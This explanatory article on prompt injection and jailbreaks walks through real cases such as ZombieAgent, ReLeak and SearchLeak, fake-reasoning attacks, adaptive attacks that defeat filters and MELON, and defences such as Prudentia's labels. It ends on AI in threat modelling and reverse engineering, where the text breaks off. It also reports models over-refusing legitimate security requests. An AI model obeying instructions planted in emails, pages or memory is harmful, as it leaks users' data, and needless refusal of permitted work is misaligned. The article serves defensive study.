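Babo and two colleagues had found an earlier attack called ShadowLeak, in which ChatGPT added stolen data to a web address and then opened it. OpenAI responded by letting ChatGPT open only addresses it had received in full. For ZombieAgent, Babo supplied a set of complete addresses, and the order in which ChatGPT opened them spelled out the stolen data. OpenAI's rule blocked one way of sending data out, but ChatGPT still followed instructions in an email. OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December 2025 without explaining how, as TechRadar's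 *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports.

On 3 December 2026, the team behind EchoLeak, now part of the network security company Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot in Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026). This time, the researchers used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Copilot did not follow direct commands in an email but could follow ones that looked like legitimate requests.

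Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes three attacks that each got data out of Copilot in a different way. One hid the data in an image address, which Microsoft's search engine Bing then fetched. In another, Copilot created a document containing a link, and Microsoft's background systems opened the link when they processed the file, which could happen after the conversation had ended. The third used Copilot's ability to run code. Microsoft meant to cut that code off from the internet, but the researchers found a way around the restriction.

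The attacks could reach emails, documents and financial information that the victim had permission to see. Cato reported them between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft fixed the last one on 15 November. The researchers knew of no affected customers, but they concluded that Microsoft had made too little progress since EchoLeak. Copilot had gained new abilities by then, and two of the three attacks used its ability to create files or run code.

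These cases prove that the attacks work on real products, but they don't show how often criminals use them. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents.

### How jailbreaks differ from prompt injection

In a typical jailbreak, the attacker is the person using the model, and they get it to produce something its provider prohibits. The harm usually falls on someone else, such as the people who receive a fake bank email that the model wrote.

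In the support mailbox attack, an outsider harms the company and its customers. The attacker breaks a rule about who may give the agent orders.

Direct prompt injection is harder to distinguish from a jailbreak because the user is the attacker in both cases. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of Kevin Liu, a Stanford student who got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions by typing a short request. This could have harmed only Microsoft. It makes sense to call it prompt injection because Liu's request overrode the developer's rule that the instructions stay private.

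An attacker can also get a victim to submit the malicious text. In SearchLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise search, a link contained instructions for Copilot. When the victim clicked it, Copilot received the instructions as if the victim had typed them. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) lists emails, meeting details, private files and login codes among the data at risk. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, according to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*.

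Some attacks are both injections and jailbreaks. Suppose an attacker emails the support agent and gets it to write a convincing fake bank message and send it to every customer on file. This attack harms both the company and its customers. It is an injection because the agent follows a stranger's instructions, and a jailbreak because the agent writes something the model should refuse to write even for an employee.

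Ye and colleagues found a technique that works for both prompt injection and jailbreaks. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they are trained to act on its conclusions. The researchers added fake reasoning that concluded the request was acceptable. They first tested this as a jailbreak, with 313 harmful requests. Without the fake reasoning, none of the six models complied with more than 4% of the requests. With it, the three GPT-5 models complied with 17% to 52%, and the other three with more than 80%.

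The researchers then hid the fake reasoning and a command to upload a file of secrets in a web page that an agent had to summarise. The command alone succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on all but one model. With the fake reasoning, it succeeded in 56% to 70% of attempts.

The tested models are now old. OpenAI has since found the same weakness with GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and trained GPT-5.6 against it. MIT Technology Review reported in July 2026 that Chris Choquette-Choo, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the trick to telling someone that 1+1=3 and that they have already checked it. Newer models probably resist this version better, so the figures are more useful for understanding the attack than for estimating today's risk.

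### Why jailbreaks work

A model learns most of its abilities from an enormous range of text. Safety training comes later and covers far fewer situations. Its examples teach the model to refuse certain requests, but developers can't include every language, format and way of asking, so the model may understand an unusual request without recognising that it should refuse it.

The fake reasoning experiments show that the models responded to how the text sounded and hardly at all to whether it made sense. When Ye and colleagues had another model rewrite the fake reasoning so that it made the same argument but no longer sounded like the target model, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. In a separate test, they replaced plausible arguments with absurd ones, such as a claim that the user's green shirt made the request acceptable. The success rate was 63% for the plausible arguments and 60% for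 the absurd ones.

Jailbreaks also work because developers want models to be helpful. A model that refuses every question about poisons can't help a parent whose child has swallowed a cleaning product. Developers therefore train models to answer when a request seems to have a good purpose, so attackers make up a good purpose for harmful requests.

IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* reports that Cisco Talos, a threat research team, studied prompts from real attackers and found in August 2026 that most of them used no sophisticated tricks. They often just claimed to have permission, for example by saying they were taking part in a bug bounty programme, which pays people to report vulnerabilities. The tools in the study included Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

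Refusing all such requests would also stop honest testers. OpenAI's identity checks are meant to ease this problem. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos told IT Brew that he found it hard to see a way around the problem.

### Weaknesses in the systems around the model

Attackers don't always need to fool the model. SANS, a security training organisation, teaches testers to look for other parts of an AI system that companies leave exposed to the internet, including the servers that run the models, the software that connects them to tools, the databases that store documents for retrieval, and the dashboards that staff use to monitor the models. Someone who breaks into the document database can read it without writing a prompt.

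Excessive permissions are common and can cause a leak even without an attack. Microsoft 365 Copilot shows employees only the files they already have permission to see. But many companies have old sharing links and overly broad groups, so an employee may have permission to read a confidential layoff plan without knowing it exists. Copilot can find it in seconds. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the AI security company Zenity, said in People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* that permission systems relied partly on people giving up when information was hard to find, whereas agents can keep searching without getting tired.

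Permissions on the agents themselves matter too. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* that researchers needed only one edit permission to create a rogue agent on Google's AI platform. One compromised agent could then take over every other agent in the same project. Separately, XM Cyber researchers found that a person with minimal access to Google's Vertex AI could take control of the powerful accounts that Google creates to run its agents. According to The Hacker News, Google replied that the services were working as intended, so it was left to customers to check who had that access.

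An agent that works unattended also needs stored credentials, such as the password or digital key that opens the support mailbox. An attacker who controls the agent can use this access without seeing the credentials. Check Point Research demonstrated this with ChatGPT, as TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains. ChatGPT ran each user's code in a separate container, but all the containers could leave notes in a shared internal service. The researchers used these notes to pass instructions to a victim's session. ChatGPT then fetched messages from the victim's connected Gmail account and left them where the attacker's session could collect them. The attack required the victim to open a prompt or a shared conversation from the attacker. OpenAI has closed the shared service.

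Third-party tools and connectors give attackers more ways in and let them do more damage. In a survey by the security company Menlo, 36% of consumers said they had given AI agents access to their email. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how researchers at Salt Labs exploited this kind of access. They sent disguised code to a Gmail account connected to the AI agent Manus. Manus ran the code while trying to decode the message, and warned the user about the email only afterwards. The developers have fixed that flaw. Biasini also warned about "skills", add-on instructions that users download for their agents, because anyone can publish a malicious one.

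An attacker can poison a retrieval source by planting text that the application will later fetch. Applications usually choose documents whose meaning is close to the user's question, so an attacker wants a document that matches many questions. For EchoLeak, Ravia's team wrote a long email that seemed to cover a range of staff topics, such as leave and the training of new employees, and Copilot retrieved it in response to various ordinary questions. In the support agent, a false passage in the returns policy could similarly affect every customer whose question matched it.

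An attacker can also poison an agent's memory. Radware found that ZombieAgent could store a malicious instruction in ChatGPT's memory, where it remained after the conversation ended. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that memory poisoning was one of four attacks on agents that separate research teams published within ten days in July. If the support agent had saved such an instruction, the company would have to find and remove it from memory as well as delete the attacker's email.

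## Which defences work, and how far?

Developers can defend against prompt injection by training the model to ignore commands from untrusted sources, filtering the text that goes in and out, restricting which actions that text can trigger, and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. The best models now resist most attempts, but attackers who can keep trying still get through. Controls on the agent's actions look more promising, but they also stop the agent from doing some useful work.

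### Training the model to rank instructions

Providers teach a model to rank the roles by showing it documents with planted commands and rewarding it for carrying on with the user's task. This training needs no changes to the application and helps every product that uses the model. It works well against known attacks. By mid-2025, the fixed attacks in early benchmarks no longer succeeded on leading models, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). Recent Gemini models and some Claude models also resist more than 99% of the attacks that people devised for a public competition by the security company Gray Swan.

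A new attack may still succeed, since nothing outside the model checks whose instructions it follows.

### Filters on input and output

A filter is often a smaller model that classifies text as safe or suspicious. An input filter checks the customer's email before the agent reads it. An output filter checks the agent's reply or tool call before it takes effect. If either filter finds a problem, the program blocks the text.

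Filters are easy to add and catch crude attacks, such as an email that tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can always reword a command. A strict filter also blocks honest customers, who might write "please ignore my last email and cancel the order".

### How adaptive attacks beat 12 defences

An adaptive attacker changes the attack to suit the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 defences this way. The developers of most of them had reported attack success rates close to zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and later presented the work at the USENIX Security conference.

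The defences work in four ways:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from the rest, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording that a program has optimised to prevent jailbreaks.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers is for jailbreaks and the other two are for prompt injection.
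- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the untrusted text probably caused it.

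In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposed some text, tried it on the defended system, scored the result and used the best attempts to write new ones. In the search version, an LLM rewrote the most promising attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. In the reinforcement learning version, the researchers also trained the attacking model on its scores. A third version used the target model's internal calculations to choose which words to change, but the researchers considered it unreliable and tried it on only one defence. They also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 entrants.

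The table shows results for seven of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks with planted injections. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a template that comes with the benchmark. The attack figures are the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Search attack | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
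| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

PIGuard gave the most protection, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it. PromptGuard barely reduced the number of tasks completed but gave almost no protection. One attack on Protect AI was a note claiming that company policy required staff to delete a tracking file whenever they rescheduled a meeting. A filter can't easily block such a note without also blocking real office messages.

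The other five defences failed too. Attacks succeeded in 98% of tests against RPO and in every test against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model, the success rate rose from a reported 2% with fixed attacks to 96%. MetaSecAlign completed 73% of tasks, compared with 57% for the original Llama, so training against injection doesn't have to make a model less useful. Against Data Sentinel, the attackers passed the secret-key test and got the model to do a different task from the one it was given, with more than 80% accuracy.

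When MELON protected a Llama model, the search attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios if the attacker didn't know the defence and in 95% if they did. The improved attack told any system summarising the file to skip the malicious instruction, so nothing suspicious happened on MELON's second run.

People did even better than the search attack. On 29 scenarios that both tried, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. People had an advantage, though, because many of them could try each scenario and the search attack had only one run.

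Defences had looked better in earlier tests because those tests reused the same attacks. A developer could train or adjust a defence on known examples, and it could then pass the test without being able to stop new attacks. With no added defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted AgentDojo's fixed attack in every scenario, but the search attack succeeded in 75% of them.

The attackers had advantages that a criminal might lack, such as plenty of computing power and access to a filter's confidence score after each attempt. The results prove that determined attackers can beat these defences, but they don't predict how often real attacks succeed.

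### Do newer models resist better?

The 2026 findings are similar for added defences and somewhat better for the models themselves. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark from June, makes adaptive testing more efficient by having an LLM improve each attack with a small number of queries. PIGuard blocked all the fixed attacks on GPT-4o mini, but adaptive attacks succeeded 28% of the time. Of the ten defences in the study, some that control the agent's actions still protected it.

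In November 2026, Kurakin's team at Google DeepMind published a harder test, in which 16 AI agents search for injections together. Each agent can try up to 20 versions of an attack, allowing up to 320 attempts per scenario. The agents can also look at the best versions so far and leave notes for each other.

The attacker's goal in each of the 100 scenarios is unrelated to the user's request, and it need not be harmful. In one, a user books a tutoring session and the injection tries to make the agent record a blood pressure reading. A model might refuse to email a password because it recognises the danger, so refusing to record a blood pressure reading is better evidence that it ignores instructions from the wrong source.

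Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model in the test, followed an injection in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% within 320. The older Gemini models did so in 90% to 99% of scenarios within 320 attempts, and three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash) each did so in 99%.

The attacker's skill made a large difference. Argon resisted nearly all attacks by weaker models within 150 attempts, and the 13% figure comes from tests with another copy of Argon as the attacker. Argon was better than the weaker models at making the unwanted tool call look like a step the user's task required. If this pattern continues, a model that is safe at release may become easier to attack as stronger models appear.

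Kurakin and colleagues turned off the extra defences that Google places around Gemini, so these figures are for the models alone. In a smaller test, they left those defences on and attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with GLM-5.3. The attack succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts.

Jailbreaks remain possible as well, and the UK AI Security Institute found some that worked on GPT-5.6.

### Why the number of attempts matters

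Suppose each malicious email has a 1% chance of hijacking the support agent. The chance that 100 emails all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but real attempts usually aren't. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate after a hundred would have been about 99%. It was probably lower because the model resists in some scenarios however often the attacker tries.

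An attacker who learns can succeed more often as the attempts go on. Attacks succeeded in 13% of Argon's scenarios within 150 attempts. At a steady rate, they would have succeeded in about 26% within 320 attempts, but they succeeded in 34%, so the attacking agents probably improved as they went.

AI companies publish some of these rates in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and safety. The next table gives figures for Claude models from 2026. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) took the coding figures from Anthropic's June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and VentureBeat reported the older figures in February.

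| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a computer through its screen, without added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

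Anthropic also wrote in the June card that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. The trend is encouraging, but results depend heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but a low rate of successful attacks in coding is weak evidence of how well an agent that browses websites would resist them.

The 0.41% figure could be a share of attempts or a share of scenarios. If it is a share of attempts, and they are independent, an attacker who tries 200 times has about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is a share of scenarios, the model withstood all 200 attempts in nearly every scenario. A company choosing a model for its support mailbox should find out which it is.

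### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

A different approach assumes that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, so ordinary program code decides which actions the agent may take. A well-known early design is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Microsoft's more recent Prudentia (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*) builds on FIDES, an earlier system introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025).

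Prudentia gives every piece of data two labels. One marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the model combines data, the result keeps the restrictions of all its sources. Anything based partly on an untrusted email is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

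Before each tool call, the program checks these labels against a policy. In mathematical form, the call may go ahead if ℓ ⊑ π_f and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every i. Here ℓ is the label of everything the model had read when it chose the tool, and ℓᵢ is the label of each value it passes to the tool. The π terms are the strictest labels the policy accepts, and ⊑ means "no stricter than". Two policies cover most practical cases:

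- Under the trusted action policy, the model must have chosen the action without reading untrusted text. Any values that the policy lists as sensitive must also be trusted. This covers actions with consequences, such as deleting a file.
- Under the permitted flow policy, everyone who receives the data must have permission to read it. A tool that sends data out has to meet either this policy or the trusted action policy.

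If the model read even one untrusted email, it could no longer take any action that requires trust. FIDES and Prudentia avoid this by storing the email in a variable, which the main model can pass to a tool without reading the contents. A second model can read the email and answer a narrow question about it, but has no tools.

In the support agent, the design could work like this:

1. The program stores the customer's email in a variable and labels it untrusted. The main model knows only that an email has arrived.
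2. The second model reads the email and extracts an order number. If the email also contains malicious instructions, the second model has no tools with which to follow them.
3. The program looks up the order. The record's label says that only support staff and the customer who placed the order may read it.
4. Before sending the reply, the program checks the recipient. If the attacker gave another customer's order number, the check fails, and the program blocks the reply or asks an employee.

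When the main model has to read untrusted text to do its job, Prudentia makes it explain why and list the tool calls it plans to make next. The model can also ask the user to endorse the text, which means marking it as trusted. For example, if a colleague emails a list of ten tasks, the user can endorse that email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

If the labels and policies are right, untrusted text can't cause a forbidden action unless a person approves it. This guarantee holds even if the model doesn't recognise an attack, but it assumes that the user, the main model and the tools are trustworthy. It doesn't cover jailbreaks, direct injection, malicious tool descriptions or the model's own mistakes.

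Kolluri and colleagues tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark with simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Attacks diverted an ordinary agent from its task in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website. No attack succeeded against Prudentia, but the tasks only required commenting on a post or upvoting it, so the agent never had to read the untrusted text.

No attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, which follows from the design and the researchers' assumption that people would reject malicious actions. The benchmark is more useful for measuring how much work the agent could do alone. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, Prudentia completed 59% of tasks without any human approval, compared with 50% for FIDES and 24% for an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action.

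These designs have other gaps. A user might paste in text from a stranger, which the system would then treat as trusted. An injection can also do harm through words alone, for example by making a summary misleading. Another risk is that programmers make mistakes in the code that tracks the labels. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) addresses this risk by describing a small programming language for agents, with security proofs that a computer has checked. Such proofs can rule out certain coding errors, but someone still has to give each document the right label.

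The approach is harder to apply to an agent that uses a computer by looking at the screen, because the screen is untrusted. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had a model write a complete plan, with alternatives, before the agent saw anything. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers couldn't add steps to the plan, but they could trick the agent into taking the wrong alternative. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan told the agent to deal with cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site.

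### Least privilege and isolation

Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task needs. It limits what an attacker gains from an injection but doesn't stop the injection itself. David C passes on a rule from Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista, that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't look up customer records, so an agent reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

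This fits Winchester's advice at Black Hat to treat an AI deployment as an application with its own identities and permissions. In CyberWire's recording, he gave the example of an agent that helps a company's security team but also gives an attacker a new way to take over the systems it can reach. Gibler added that an agent on an employee's laptop may be able to use that person's passwords and open sessions. He recommended limiting how much damage any one account can do, whether a person or an agent is using it. A tool such as BloodHound can show what the account can reach through other accounts.

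A program can also apply least privilege to each action. Progent checks every tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and what information it may give them. When Narisetty and colleagues tested it with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%.

The researchers then tried to trick the LLM that writes Progent's rules into allowing a malicious action. The attack's success rate fell to 2.6%, perhaps because its mild wording also made the agent less likely to obey. Progent reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds its own security tools on this approach, but they acknowledge that stronger attacks might succeed.

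Isolation means running the agent where it can't reach other systems, for example in a container without internet access. This can keep a hijacked agent from sending data out, but only if every route out is blocked. ReLeak got around the restriction on Copilot's code, and the Check Point attack used a service that all of ChatGPT's containers shared. Isolation also rules out tasks that need live information or outside services.

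### Human approval

The program can require a person's approval before a risky action. This works best for rare actions that are easy to judge, such as a large refund. An employee who sees that the agent is about to send 500 customer records to an unknown address can refuse.

Human approval is less effective when requests are frequent, because people get used to approving them and stop reading carefully. Researchers call this confirmation fatigue. An attacker may also influence the description that the person sees, so that a malicious action looks routine. A good approval screen would therefore show where the information came from, who will receive it and what will change.

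Label-based designs help by asking for approval only when an action would break a policy. On AgentDojo with o3-mini, Prudentia needed about a third as many approvals as the ordinary agent. Fewer requests give a person more time to consider each one, but the evaluation did not measure whether people then make better decisions.

### Logging and monitoring

Logs can help a company stop the next attack, though they don't prevent the first successful one. David C recommends recording enough to spot suspicious activity, and these records may include the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine their attacks, so a series of failed tool calls may be an early warning. If the support agent suddenly tries to look up many customers it has no permission to see, the company can suspend it and read the emails that came in just before.

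Monitoring is least useful when the damage is quick or the attacker has practised elsewhere. Gibler pointed out that some cloud logs arrive only every five minutes, and an automated attacker can do a lot in that time. An attacker who can buy the same product could also test hundreds of emails on a private copy and send the company only the one that works. Detailed logs also create a privacy risk because they contain customers' messages, so the logs themselves need protection.

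### What the support agent would still risk

The company could combine these defences so that it doesn't depend on any one of them.

| Defence | Use in the support agent | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Choose a model with good results against adaptive attacks | A persistent attacker finds wording that works |
| Filters | Block crude injections and replies with several customers' details | The attack looks like an ordinary complaint |
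| Control of actions | Treat each email as untrusted and check who may read the reply | Someone gives a record the wrong label |
| Least privilege | Let the agent see only the record of the customer who wrote in | A criminal has taken over that customer's email account |
| Human approval | Have staff approve refunds and changes of address | A busy employee approves a bad request |
| Logging | Alert staff to failed lookups and unusual replies | The alert arrives after the reply has gone out |

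Limiting the agent to one customer's record would probably help most, since it would then have no other customers' details to leak. The program must choose the record by checking who sent the email, because an attacker could claim in the text to be someone else.

The agent could still give false information. A malicious email might cause it to tell an employee that a manager has already approved a refund. The agent could do this without breaking any rule about data or tools, so the employee would have to check the claim elsewhere. David C advises that an LLM may be the wrong tool if a company can't accept the remaining risk.

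### Can prompt injection be solved?

Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". David C likewise expects that companies can only make attacks less likely and less harmful, and he advises buyers to be wary of any product advertised as stopping them. He fears a repeat of SQL injection, which caused about a decade of breaches before safer defaults made it rare.

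Academic researchers are divided. Ye and colleagues don't rule out a fix inside the model. Kurakin and colleagues expect attackers to improve along with the models and recommend several layers of defence. The Microsoft researchers behind Prudentia are more confident, arguing that with the right labels and policies, a system can provably prevent untrusted text from causing forbidden actions.

Much of this disagreement comes from different ideas of what counts as a solution, and both positions can be right. OpenAI and David C doubt that a model can read a stranger's text and always ignore the instructions in it. The Microsoft researchers accept that a model may be fooled and limit what the agent can then do.

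It is less clear how much useful work an agent can do under such limits. Nasr and colleagues did not test designs such as CaMeL because the attacks would have been guaranteed to fail in most of the scenarios, but they noted that these designs suit only some tasks. For example, if a user asks an agent to read an email and add any meeting it requests to a calendar, the email has to influence the action, so the agent needs either a narrow rule for that case or a person's approval. Researchers have also tested these designs much less against adaptive attackers than they have tested filters and training. LaunchSafe's small study of Progent is encouraging, but it used one weak model and one type of adaptive attack.

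## How do security teams use AI in testing and reverse engineering?

The company with the support agent can also use AI for defense. Before launch, a model could draft a threat model and look for flaws in the agent's code. Later, it could help the security team work out what a suspicious email attachment does. Lagonsin lists these three tasks in the course's defensive area. AI is now very good at parts of all three, but people still have to check its work because a model has only some of the relevant information about the company, and its wrong answers look much like correct ones.

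### Drafting a threat model

A security team can give a model the agent's code, design documents and list of tools, then ask what an attacker would want, where they could get in and what they could reach from there. OpenAI's Codex Security does this from the code alone. It builds a threat model that staff can edit and then looks for the more serious vulnerabilities, according to the website Claw Times. A draft for the support agent might look like this:

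| Part | What the model might write | What a person must check |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Customer records and the power to issue refunds | Whether anything is missing, such as backups of the mailbox |
| Entry points | Incoming emails, the customer form and the returns policy | Who can really edit the returns policy, including former contractors |
| Attack paths | A malicious email makes the agent send out another customer's record | Whether the agent has the permissions that each step needs |
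| Priorities | Fix the email attack first | What a leak would cost, and whether the company can live with the fix |

The model's main limitation is that it has only the information the team gives it. The code may show which account the agent uses, but not that an administrator gave that account access to the payroll server last year. A map of current permissions, such as the one BloodHound makes, can supply this missing information. The model may also include a component that most similar products have but this one lacks.

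The team can check the draft by tracing each attack path to a real file, permission or setting. This catches things the model made up, but not things it left out. To find what is missing, the team has to ask the people who run the system what they have connected to it.

SpecterOps plans to have models do a similar job on live networks by ranking the attack paths in BloodHound. In June, SpecterOps' Jared Atkinson listed factors a model would have to account for, such as which credentials an attacker can get, which systems defenders watch, and where trust extends from one domain or cloud service to another.

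Atkinson still wants experienced people to judge how much risk the company can tolerate, what an attacker would target first in that network, and whether a technically correct fix would work in practice. In the earlier example, taking the Jamf key out of the build system would protect payroll, but it might also stop software updates from reaching staff laptops.

### Finding, confirming and fixing flaws

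Suppose a model reads the support agent's refund code and reports that nothing checks whether an order belongs to the customer who wrote in. At this point, the flaw is only a suspicion, because another part of the program may already make the check.

To confirm a suspected flaw, testers can set up a copy of the system with two invented customers and see whether one can get a refund on the other's order. If the refund goes through, the flaw is real and the testers know what it allows. If it doesn't, they still have to find out why, because a mistake in the test could hide a real flaw.

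To fix the flaw, a developer adds the missing check, repeats the test and makes sure that ordinary refunds still work. A hasty fix might refuse refunds to honest customers who write from a second email address. Attackers can still exploit the flaw until the company installs the new version.

Models can help with all of this work. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, said in May that GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier OpenAI security model, seemed better at long tasks in which it finds a bug, proposes a patch, runs tests and tries again when they fail. He considered this improvement more important than the model's benchmark gains, according to Grainger College of Engineering's *OpenAI's Daybreak Bets on Agentic Cyber Defense* (2026).

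Finding flaws is often faster than fixing them. In a count for 41 open-source projects, OpenAI listed 858 findings, 263 patches and 143 that maintainers had accepted. About one finding in six had led to an accepted patch, but the figures don't separate false findings from real ones that were waiting for a fix. The count looks older than the 458 accepted fixes that OpenAI reported elsewhere. Even false findings take up maintainers' time, and many open-source projects have only a few maintainers. In June, OpenAI said it wanted its tools to speed up the whole patching process as well as find vulnerabilities.

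Models also miss flaws. On a benchmark for testing web applications, OpenAI's newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, found 40.3% of the flaws, compared with 32% for the general model GPT-6 Astra, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). A report with no findings is therefore weak evidence that an application is safe.

A model can also test whether protections still work. In CyberWire's recording, Clint Gibler described how OpenAI's own red team places agents at different points in its network and tells them to get around particular controls. For example, the team may believe that one part of the network can never reach a certain database. An agent there keeps trying, and if it succeeds, the team knows that the belief was wrong. People could run the same tests, but few companies would pay them to do so around the clock.

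### Turning a compiled program back into code

Reverse engineering is useful when a company has a program but not its source code, as is often the case with malware. Programmers write source code in a language people can read, and a compiler turns it into machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor runs. The compiler usually drops the comments and most of the names, which the processor doesn't need.

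Analysts work back from it with two kinds of conventional software. A disassembler translates each machine instruction into a short line of text, such as an instruction to compare two numbers. A decompiler then groups those lines into conditions, loops and functions that resemble source code. A line that locks an account after too many failed logins might change like this:

```
Original:    if (failed_logins > 3) lock_account(user);
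Decompiled:  if (3 < v1) sub_4012A0(a1);
```

The program keeps its logic but not its original names, so the analyst has to work out what `sub_4012A0` does by reading that function and any others it calls. A large program may contain thousands of functions.

A language model can save a lot of time in reverse engineering by suggesting function names and summarising what each function seems to do. It might label `sub_4012A0` as the function that displays a locked-account message, or identify a common encryption method from the pattern of its arithmetic. The analyst can then start with the few functions that handle passwords or send data out. OpenAI added support for this kind of work to its security models in April 2026, according to AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity*.

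The model's names are guesses, but a plausible name is easy to mistake for a fact. In the example, `v1` might count failed attempts to contact the attacker's server, and the function might shut the program down. If the model names the function `lock_account`, later summaries may rely on that name and seem to confirm it.

Malware authors can make this worse by planting misleading text in the program. They could include instructions for any AI that analyses it, which would be another form of indirect prompt injection. Some malware keeps its main code compressed or encrypted until it runs. The decompiler may then recover only the part that unpacks the rest, and the model may describe a dangerous program as harmless.

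An analyst can check the model's explanation by running the program on an isolated machine. To test a claim that the program steals saved passwords, the analyst can plant fake ones and watch whether the program collects them. If it doesn't, the claim may still be correct, because some malware does nothing when it detects a test machine.

SpecterOps' GhostWorks lab uses OpenAI's models to study attackers' tools and the software attackers leave on computers they have broken into. The lab wants to learn how these programs avoid detection so that security software on laptops and servers can catch more of them. SpecterOps uses the findings in its services and products, but Atkinson's June account included no figures for how much time the models save or how often they are wrong.

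The best outside evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which includes reverse engineering in a set of short hacking tests. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt. AISI estimates that each would take a human expert more than eight hours. AISI gives no separate score for reverse engineering. The tests also have definite right answers, whereas an analyst studying new malware often can't be sure they've found everything.

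### What GPT-5.6-Cyber's 95% means

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber in August 2026, when many defenders were finding that the leading models refused their requests, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported. It is a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that has extra training in security work and refuses fewer requests. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI compared the models on its own set of advanced requests, such as developing exploits and getting past login checks.

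| Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|
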